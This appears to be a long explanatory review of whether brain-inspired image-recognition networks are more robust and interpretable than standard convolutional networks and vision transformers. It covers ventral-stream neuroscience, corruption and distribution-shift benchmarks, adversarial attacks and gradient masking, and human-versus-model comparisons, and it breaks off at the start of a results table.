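# Are brain-inspired vision models more robust and interpretable than standard deep networks?

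## What makes a vision model brain-inspired, and why it might be more robust

Brain-inspired vision models are image-recognition networks designed to copy a particular feature of the primate visual system. Standard networks classify ordinary photographs very well but can fail when images are altered by noise, blur or deliberate tampering, and people often cope better with the same changes. Researchers therefore hope that networks with more brain-like features will be more robust, meaning that they stay accurate when images are altered. They also hope that people will find such networks easier to understand. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, claim both benefits for brain-inspired methods but concede that these methods lag far behind conventional deep learning in overall accuracy.

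### How standard networks classify an image

To a computer, a colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides a small filter, itself a grid of numbers called weights, over every position in the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. For a single-colour image I and a filter w, the response at position (x, y) is

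r(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j))

where the sum runs over the cells of the filter and b is an adjustable constant. Take a filter three cells square with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and let b be zero. Over a patch of even brightness the products cancel and the response is 0. Where the left column is black (0) and the right column white (1), the response is 3. The filter picks out vertical edges of that kind wherever they fall, and the grid of its responses is a feature map.

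A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each small block of the map, so moving an edge by a pixel or two often leaves the result unchanged. The next layer applies new filters to the pooled maps and responds to combinations of edges, and so on through the network. The last layer has one unit for each category, and the most active unit gives the answer. The network learns its weights during training, when a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to errors on labelled images and adjusts it to reduce them. Much of this work relies on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs whose associated challenge has a thousand categories (Lindsay, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, 2020).

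*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) calls vision transformers the dominant architecture in computer vision. A transformer cuts the image into square patches; a picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It converts each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. In the next step, self-attention, the network computes three shorter lists from each patch's list: a query q, a key k and a value v. Each patch i then takes in a weighted sum of the values of all patches. The weight on patch j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of a key, and the weights for each patch i add up to 1. A patch showing a wheel can therefore draw on a patch showing a windscreen at the other side of the picture. After a dozen or so rounds, a final layer turns the result into a category. Self-attention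 connects every patch with every other in every round, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood and pooling discards detail as the signal moves through the network.

### How the brain does it

Primates recognise objects mainly with the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the back of the brain along its side. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to primary visual cortex (V1), then through areas V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT).

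Each neuron on this route has a receptive field, the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can change the neuron's firing. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington first used the idea for the area of skin where a stimulus could trigger a reflex, and Hartline extended it to light. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) give typical figures for the central 10 degrees of vision in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

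| Area | Receptive field | Delay after the image appears | What drives the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1° | about 50 ms | edges and stripes at a particular angle |
| V2 | about 2° | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4° | about 70 ms | curves |
| IT | about 10° | about 90 ms | faces, bodies and other meaningful things |

The right-hand column simplifies how IT neurons respond. Kar and DiCarlo note that when experimenters show large sets of natural photographs, these neurons respond to a much more mixed assortment.

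The stream has to overcome the invariance problem, which DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, regard as the crux of recognition. A car in shade at the end of a street produces a different pattern on the retina from the same car close up in sunlight, and the visual system must recognize both as the same car while still distinguishing it from a van. DiCarlo and colleagues picture all the patterns that one object can produce as a sheet in a space with one axis for each neuron. At the retina, the sheets for different objects are crumpled together. By IT, they are flatter and separate, and a simple weighted sum over a few hundred neurons is enough to tell the objects apart. Within about 100 ms, the stream puts the information from the retina into a more usable form, without adding to it.

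Because of that speed, DiCarlo and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that signals run largely one way, with each area doing part of the processing. They also describe a rival account, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones to help resolve weak or missing evidence, such as a hidden edge. The disagreement matters for robustness because standard networks pass signals only one way. If the brain copes with damaged images by using feedback, these networks lack the mechanism it relies on.

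### A shared ancestry

Convolutional networks resemble the ventral stream because their inventors based the design on it. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field consists of adjoining strips, some where light excites the cell and others where light suppresses it, so the cell responds best to a slit at one angle and in one place. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, which they called complex, were also selective for angle but much less sensitive to position. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that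 share a preferred angle but have slightly different locations. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally.

A modest kind of robustness was the aim of brain-inspired vision models from the beginning. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network that alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on the simple cells of the visual cortex, with layers of C-cells, modelled on its complex cells. All the S-cells in one group apply the same weights at different positions, and a C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does. The receptive fields grow with each pair of layers, until a C-cell in the last layer covers the whole image. The network learned without labels. After repeated exposure to a set of patterns, it responded to each one by activating a single C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern lay and despite small changes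 in its shape or size.

Fukushima acknowledged that his model departed from biology. It used Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, which some recordings already contradicted, and it kept cells' connections identical at every position, although nobody knew of a mechanism that would do this in real cells. Every convolutional network still uses identical connections across positions.

HMAX ("Hierarchical Model and X"), which Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999, defined the pooling step exactly by having each C-cell take the value of its most active input. If the cell added its inputs instead, several poor matches could produce the same total as one good match, and the total would no longer indicate whether the feature was present. Lindsay describes HMAX as very robust to image variations and reports that hierarchical models of this type corresponded to the first 100 to 150 ms of human visual processing.

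None of these programs could recognise everyday objects as well as a person can. The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network that performed far better than earlier systems on the ImageNet challenge. It kept the old design but added large-scale backpropagation and a great many labelled photographs. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) reports that, during training, AlexNet's first-layer filters came to resemble Gabor functions, the striped patches with fading edges that neuroscientists use to describe cells in V1.

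After that, the two lines of work diverged. Engineers varied the depth and layout of their networks to score better on benchmarks, and Lindsay writes that correspondence with biology was "not a driving factor". Vision transformers draw even less on the brain. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* notes that transformer attention did not come from the brain's attention circuits, and that even convolutional networks drew on signal processing and optimisation as well as on Hubel and Wiesel's work.

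### What counts as brain-inspired

Given this history, every convolutional network is brain-inspired in a weak sense, so a comparison with standard networks needs a stricter definition. Here, a brain-inspired model is a vision network whose wiring, training signal or training images include a specific feature of biological vision that standard models lack. A standard model is a convolutional network or vision transformer trained on ordinary images, with no feature added to copy the brain.

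A plain ResNet is a standard model by this test. ResNets are very deep convolutional networks with residual connections, which carry a signal past a few layers and then add it back in. The cortex also has connections that bypass areas, but engineers added residual connections because very deep networks were hard to train without them.

Dropout comes closer to being brain-inspired but doesn't qualify. This training method switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which looks a little like the unreliability of real neurons. But its purpose is to stop the network from depending too heavily on a few units, and many standard models use it. Its noise also differs from the noise in the cortex. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the firing of cortical neurons as roughly Poisson, which means that the variability grows with the firing rate, whereas dropout silences units regardless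 of how active they are. A network with noise like that of cortical neurons would count as brain-inspired.

Training a network on blurred images counts as brain-inspired if the blur copies a feature of biological vision, such as by starting heavy and clearing in step with an infant's improving eyesight. Random blur added to make the training set more varied is data augmentation, an ordinary engineering technique. The distinction is a little awkward, because two networks could receive the same blurred images in a different order and only one would count as brain-inspired. A good experiment would be to shuffle the order and see whether the benefit survives.

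A vision model is brain-inspired because of its design, not because its parts are named after brain areas. CORnet-S, a convolutional network whose blocks are named V1, V2, V4 and IT, qualifies because it has recurrent connections, through which activity loops back into the circuit it came from. Whether a model's activity resembles the brain's has to be measured separately. Baghel and colleagues tested how well the layers of eight networks predicted electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten people looking at photographs, and the "IT" layer of CORnet-S scored in the same low range as the deepest layers of the other convolutional networks. A standard model may also score well on similarity to the brain. Kar and DiCarlo recount how the units of ordinary convolutional networks turned out to behave much like neurons in the ventral stream.

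Capsule networks are harder to classify as brain-inspired. They group units into capsules, each of which represents an object or part along with properties such as its position and angle. Lindsay cites evidence that one such network handled degraded images better than others, but finds it unclear what a capsule corresponds to in the visual system. Capsule networks count as brain-inspired only to the extent that biological vision also recognizes objects by their parts.

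The models that pass the test fall into several families. Some networks begin with a front end that imitates the retina and V1. Feedback networks send signals from later layers to earlier ones. Topographic networks arrange their units on a sheet and push neighbouring units to respond alike. Wu Tsai Neuro, a Stanford neuroscience institute, describes an example in which this produced maps like those in V1. Other networks learn partly from recordings of brain activity. Others train on images that follow the development of infant vision. Part-based models identify an object from its parts and their arrangement.

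### The argument for robustness

The case for expecting these models to be more robust has four premises.

1. Human vision withstands changes to images that break standard models.
2. An identifiable feature of the visual system is responsible.
3. A network given that feature inherits the robustness.
4. Cheaper means, such as more varied training data, do not give the same gain.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a network with the right feature will be more robust than a standard model. Premise 4 gives the reason to build such a network, since engineers who could get the same robustness from extra data would have little use for the neuroscience. The argument can fail even if its conclusion is true, because a copied feature might make a network more robust without being what makes human vision robust.

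Premise 1 is about behaviour, and a fair comparison of people and models can settle it. In 2020, Lindsay cited several studies in which noise, blur or occlusion (something in front of the object hiding part of it) lowered accuracy, usually by more in convolutional networks than in people. If a standard model lost no more accuracy than people on the same altered images, that would refute the premise for that kind of alteration, though perhaps not for others. People who have time to study a picture benefit from eye movements and feedback within the visual system, so Lindsay recommends flashing the image briefly and then showing a second pattern that cuts further processing short.

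Visual experience offers an alternative explanation to Premise 2. People see objects in all sorts of light and weather for years before anyone tests them, and Lindsay left open whether animals owe their good vision to such varied exposure or to built-in structure. In flies, much of it seems to come from structure. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as about as close to a literal convolutional network as biology could get, and rearing flies in darkness alters their visual behaviour only subtly. This is weak evidence about primates, whose vision may depend far more on learning.

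Better evidence ties robustness to a particular mechanism. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution*, reasoned that if recurrent circuits are critical, primates should outperform one-way networks on some images, and the brain should take longer to process those images. In the 2019 paper of the same title, they reported that object identity could be read from monkey IT about 30 ms later for the challenging images than for control images. The top layers of convolutional networks predicted about half of the variance in the earliest IT response, but less than a fifth at 150 to 200 ms, when object identity became readable for many of the challenging images. The delay fits recurrence well, but an experimenter would have to silence the loops one at a time to find out which are responsible. Premise 2 would be false for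 a given feature if an animal recognised altered images just as well without it. The premise would also be in doubt if robustness turned out to depend on the variety of an animal's experience rather than its wiring.

Testing premise 3 requires two networks that match in size, training images and training time and differ only in the copied feature. If the network with the feature does no better on altered images, the premise fails for that feature. A gain would not be enough to confirm the premise, because random filters in place of a copied V1 might help just as much, in which case the gain would not come from anything taken from the brain. A feature copied on its own may also fail to help because features may work only in combination. Fukushima had to balance two demands within a single type of cell, because stronger inhibition made an S-cell better at separating similar patterns but less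 tolerant of distorted ones.

Premise 4 depends on how well the alternatives work, so it may become more or less true as they improve. The main alternatives are data augmentation and adversarial training, which adds images computationally altered to make the model err to the training set. Both have had clear limits. Lindsay reported that training on one type of noise protected a network against that type but not against new ones, and Mumuni and Mumuni object that adversarial training works only against the attacks it covers and can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. If a standard model became equally robust through augmentation, without needing more computing or losing more accuracy on ordinary images, premise 4 would be false even if the other three were true. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, and a weaker version of the premise would hold if the copied feature made a network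 more robust even when it had already been trained on the varied data.

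## What robustness means and how it is tested

In the argument for brain-inspired models, "robustness" refers to at least five properties. A network may tolerate common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. It may cope with a change in the style or source of its images, such as from photographs to cartoons. It may withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker computes to make that particular network err. It may recognise partly hidden objects. It may also keep working after damage to its own weights, which can be tested with unaltered images.

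Corruptions and adversarial perturbations are easy to confuse, because both can look like faint noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate them as an average case and a worst case:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

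Here f is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a perturbation and ε is the maximum size of perturbation the attacker may use. A network could correctly classify 99 of every 100 noisy copies of each photograph and still score zero for adversarial robustness, because an attacker needs only one copy that the network misclassifies.

Experimenters test robustness to occlusion by covering more and more of the object and recording accuracy at each step. To test robustness to damage, they delete or randomly alter a growing share of the model's weights, leaving the images unchanged.

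Improving one property can worsen another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet that replaced each photograph's textures with the style of a randomly chosen painting. This network beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion they tried, but it did worse on blurred images, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 60%. A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can also improve robustness to other changes. Attackers had already got round adversarial logit pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made predictions much steadier across a set of everyday changes that included slight shifts in brightness and tilt.

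### Common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to ImageNet photographs reserved for testing. Three types are noise, four are blur (from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). They discourage training on these corruptions because they want to test how a network handles ones it hasn't seen.

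Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network's average error across the five severities of fog is 40% and AlexNet's is 64%. Its corruption error for fog is 40/64, or 62.5%.

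A network may have a low mCE only because it is more accurate in general, including on clean images. Relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing by AlexNet's result. If the network in the example has a clean error of 25% and AlexNet one of 44%, its relative corruption error is (40 − 25)/(64 − 44), or 75%, which is worse than the 62.5% it gets without the subtraction. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNets, although ordinary mCE fell.

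ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because researchers have used slightly different versions of the procedure, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes. The benchmark also has only fifteen corruptions, few enough that a distortion used in training could resemble one of them by chance or design. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists later test sets that offer a check, including ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions look different from the originals, and ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the 3D geometry of a scene to make effects such as fog more realistic.

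### Changes of style and source

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a distribution shift as synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. ImageNet-C is synthetic. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a natural shift in style with 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, toys and origami figures. ImageNet's own annotators were told to collect only photographs, so networks trained on it see few such images. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.

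Researchers have disagreed about whether synthetic tests predict performance under natural shifts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a counterexample using ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as cartoons and paintings. Two augmentation methods together cut a ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change in clean error. But when they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and no augmentation method helped much. One possible explanation they suggest is that augmentation helps mainly when a shift changes textures and fine detail, which would reconcile the two sets of results. A brain-inspired model that scores well on the synthetic corruptions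 in ImageNet-C might therefore do well on cartoons but still fail on unfamiliar buildings.

The cue-conflict test measures a preference, and robustness only indirectly. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to people and to networks. People saw each image for 300 ms, followed by a noise pattern. The score is

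shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This score can mislead because it excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A nearly useless network that classified 30 images by shape, 10 by texture and the other 1,240 as something unrelated would still have a shape bias of 75%.

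*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) raises a different objection, that the images contain far more texture than shape because the texture also fills the background. Gradually restoring a whitened background increased a ResNet-50's preference for texture, so part of the measured texture bias comes from the images. But people chose shape when they saw the same images, so the difference between people and networks remains.

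### Accuracy, drop and share retained

Even when researchers agree on the test images, they can score them in ways that give different winners. Take two invented networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 60% | 35% |
| Drop in accuracy | 20 points | 15 points |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 75% | 70% |

Network A has higher absolute accuracy and retains a larger share of its clean accuracy, but B has the smaller drop. If B had scored 40% on the corrupted images, it would have retained 80% of its clean accuracy, and A would have led only on absolute accuracy. Drop and share retained can both make a weak network look good. For example, a network that labels every picture "dog" loses almost no accuracy when the pictures are corrupted.

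Taori and colleagues propose effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They plot the accuracy of 78 standard models on the shifted images against their accuracy on clean ones and fit a line, after rescaling both axes. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a clean accuracy of a, a network's effective robustness is

ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on clean images)

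Suppose the line predicts 62% accuracy on corrupted images for network A and 30% for network B. If A scores 60% and B scores 35%, their effective robustness, ρ, is −2 and +5 points respectively. B has the higher effective robustness, but A still classifies more of the corrupted images correctly. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a technique is added to a given network. A useful technique makes both ρ and τ positive.

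Both measures are necessary because adversarial training can improve one while worsening the other. On a test that scores each network by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s by 8.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found in tests with ImageNet-R that adversarial training narrowed the error gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points but increased the error on both.

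The fitted line is not always straight. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Comparing two networks on opposite sides of the bend would be misleading.

### How an adversarial attack works

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps that way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the update as

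x(k+1) = P( x(k) + η · ∇L(x(k)) )

where x(k) is the image after k steps, η is the step size and L is the loss. The projection P moves the image back to the nearest valid one within distance ε of the original. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.

Researchers usually measure that distance with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker changes two pixel values by 0.03 and 0.04, the norms are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of each element of the gradient. A common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

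Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The figure can be interpreted only if the norm, the perturbation limit and the attack are known. Protection under one norm may not carry over to others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures.

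### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Robust accuracy is measured as the share of images on which one attack failed, and a better attack might succeed. Gradient masking is the most common reason robustness is overestimated. The attack fails because it gets no useful gradient from the network, even though small changes to the image would still cause a misclassification.

Croce and Hein show how this can happen with the usual loss, cross-entropy. A network turns its final scores zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ, and the gradient of the loss is

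∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct category and the sum covers all the others. Suppose the network is so confident that the computer rounds p_y to 1 and every other pᵢ to 0. Every term is then zero. PGD adds zero to the image at each step and returns the original photograph, the network classifies it correctly, and the experimenter counts the image as robust.

Multiplying all of a network's final scores by a large constant can make it look more robust to some attacks than it is, without changing any of its decisions. One published CIFAR-10 network with very large scores had 79.67% accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks.

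Athalye and colleagues describe three sources of bad gradients. Some networks contain steps, such as rounding, that have no usable gradient. Others are random, so the gradient changes from run to run. Others pass their output back through the network many times, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. Brain-inspired models could have all three problems, since real neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, respond differently to the same stimulus each time and are connected in feedback loops.

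Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of their techniques runs the network as usual but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

They also list signs that a network may have masked gradients. A one-step attack may work better than a many-step one, or an attack that doesn't use gradients may work better than one that does. Random search may find errors that a gradient-based attack missed. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, though such an attacker should always succeed. A network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

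### Attacking networks that behave randomly

Suppose a network adds fresh noise to its units on every run, in imitation of cortical neurons. The attacker calculates a gradient under one draw of the noise, and the network then classifies the image under another. A perturbation that suits the first draw may do nothing under the second. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws at each step:

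∇L ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(x, θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the i-th draw. Effects peculiar to one draw tend to cancel, and what remains is a direction that raises the loss under most of them. Athalye and colleagues used averages of ten draws against a defence that randomly switches off units. Its inventors had tested it with a single step. The stronger attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

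Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain the effect geometrically. For a linear classifier, the distance an attack must cover to change the answer to a given wrong category is

r = m / (g · cos α)

where m is the correct category's lead over the wrong one, g is the length of that lead's gradient, and α is the angle between the attack and the most damaging direction under the draw that the network uses. At 60° the attack has to go twice as far as at 0°, and at 90° it never gets there. Averaging over more draws makes the attack's direction less variable and so tends to reduce α, but it cannot reduce it to zero, because the network's own draw remains unpredictable. Some of a random network's robustness may therefore be real. An experimenter can find out how much by increasing n until accuracy stops falling.

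### What AutoAttack adds

Many researchers test their own defences with a PGD attack whose step size and loss happen to suit the defence badly. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removes those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a variant of the following loss:

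DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. A further attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

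Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without internal randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight, and one network fell from 64.25% to zero. Adversarially trained networks held up much better, with a well-known early example falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. For networks with internal randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step.

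They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Brain-inspired models may need adaptive attacks more than most models do. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 144 networks with AutoAttack but had to leave out seven with a simulated V1 at the front, because altered or masked gradients prevented the attack from running. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how robust those models are. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the attack produced no robust accuracy figures for the seven models.

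### The saturated networks of 2017

An early brain-inspired defence shows how convincingly masked gradients can pass for robustness. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from a common explanation of adversarial perturbations, which is that a unit summing many inputs with small weights is vulnerable because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Real neurons receive inputs on branching dendrites that behave more like switches, so only tens or hundreds of inputs add up linearly. Small disturbances should then die out before they spread.

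Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They pushed the units of ordinary networks towards switch-like behaviour by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ φ(h)

The sum covers every unit in every layer, h is a unit's total input, and φ(h) is small where the unit's output curve is flat. For a sigmoid unit, whose output σ(h) follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, φ(h) is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which peaks in the middle of the curve and falls toward zero at both ends. They raised λ gradually during training until most units were saturated, or on the flat parts of their curves.

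They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on the attacked digits was:

| Training | Sigmoid network | Rectified-linear network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| Adversarial | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
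| Saturated | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks were never trained on attacked images, and their clean accuracy was within three points of the ordinary networks'. The result seemed to hold under stronger attacks. In some cases 30 million steps of gradient descent could not turn a 3 into a 7, and a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss failed on most pairs of digits. Nayebi and Ganguli found that the saturated networks' output barely changed over long distances between images, and thought this flatness probably protected the networks.

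Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, interpreted the flatness differently. They trained their own saturated networks and reproduced the effect, with the sigmoid version keeping 96.6% accuracy under the one-step attack. But more than 98% of the gradient elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged.

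They made the sigmoid curves less steep when calculating the gradient. This restored the gradient and barely changed the units' activity. When they gave the resulting images to the original network, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. Images made with a similar adjustment to the last layer of the rectified-linear network reduced that network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain the same attack would defeat the original networks. They also did not test the convolutional network, which had the best result. The 30-million-step attack is also slightly puzzling because Nayebi and Ganguli reported that the image kept changing. The attack's gradient therefore cannot have been exactly zero throughout, though it may not have pointed in a useful direction.

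Nayebi and Ganguli also made an argument that did not depend on saturation. Their networks, like the brain, had many weights near zero and a few very large ones, and they calculated that such weights make even a linear classifier harder to fool. But Brendel and Bethge's networks developed a similar distribution of weights and were fooled anyway. These results remove the main evidence that saturation protects artificial neurons, though they do not rule out that dendrites protect real ones.

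### A fair comparison

The brain-inspired model and the standard one should match in size, training images and training time, so that only the copied feature differs. A fair comparison should also meet these conditions:

- If the training images are themselves the brain-inspired feature, both networks' images come from the same photographs.
- The networks use similar amounts of computing per image. A feedback network that runs five times on each picture does more work than a one-way network with the same number of weights.
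- The rest of the training recipe is the same, including any routine cropping or flipping of the images.
- Clean accuracy is similar. If it cannot be, the researchers report effective robustness as well as absolute accuracy on the altered images.
- The researchers train each network several times from different random starting weights (seeds) and report the spread, since a gap of a point or two may be luck.
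- Adversarial tests include AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the brain-inspired feature itself, with averaged gradients if the network is random.
- A standard model with strong data augmentation serves as a further baseline, and the researchers also try the augmentation and the brain-inspired feature together.

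## How robust standard models and human vision are today

The argument for brain-inspired models assumes that human vision can handle changes to images that cause standard models to fail. In 2018 that was true of noise, blur and most other distortions. The best standard models have since caught up with people on many kinds of altered photographs, mainly by training on far more images. People still do well when motion is the only cue, while many networks fail.

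### People against three networks in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Both sorted photographs, altered in twelve ways, into 16 everyday categories such as dog or chair. People gave 82,880 answers in a laboratory. They saw each image for 200 ms before a noise pattern replaced it, to limit feedback in the brain, and clicked on a category.

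People and networks coped about equally well with changes of colour. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur, rotation and warping distortions called eidolons. As the images got worse, people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle".

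The second half of the experiment bears on whether data augmentation can replace neuroscience. A ResNet-50 trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, so an ordinary architecture was good enough when the distortion was known in advance. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions and tested them on a ninth. The ninth was either uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person. Accuracy on the noise left out of training was only 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

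### What larger training sets changed

By 2021 the comparison looked very different. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets used distortions like those tested in 2018. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

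One of the models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a matching image and caption more alike and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. It counts as a standard model here because learning from captions doesn't copy a feature of the visual system.

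The table gives average accuracy over the 17 sets for some of the models. The averages leave out the easiest version of each graded distortion and any version on which people scored below 20%. The last column, error consistency, measures the extent to which a model's mistakes fall on the same images as people's.

| Model | Type | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
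|---|---|---|---|---|
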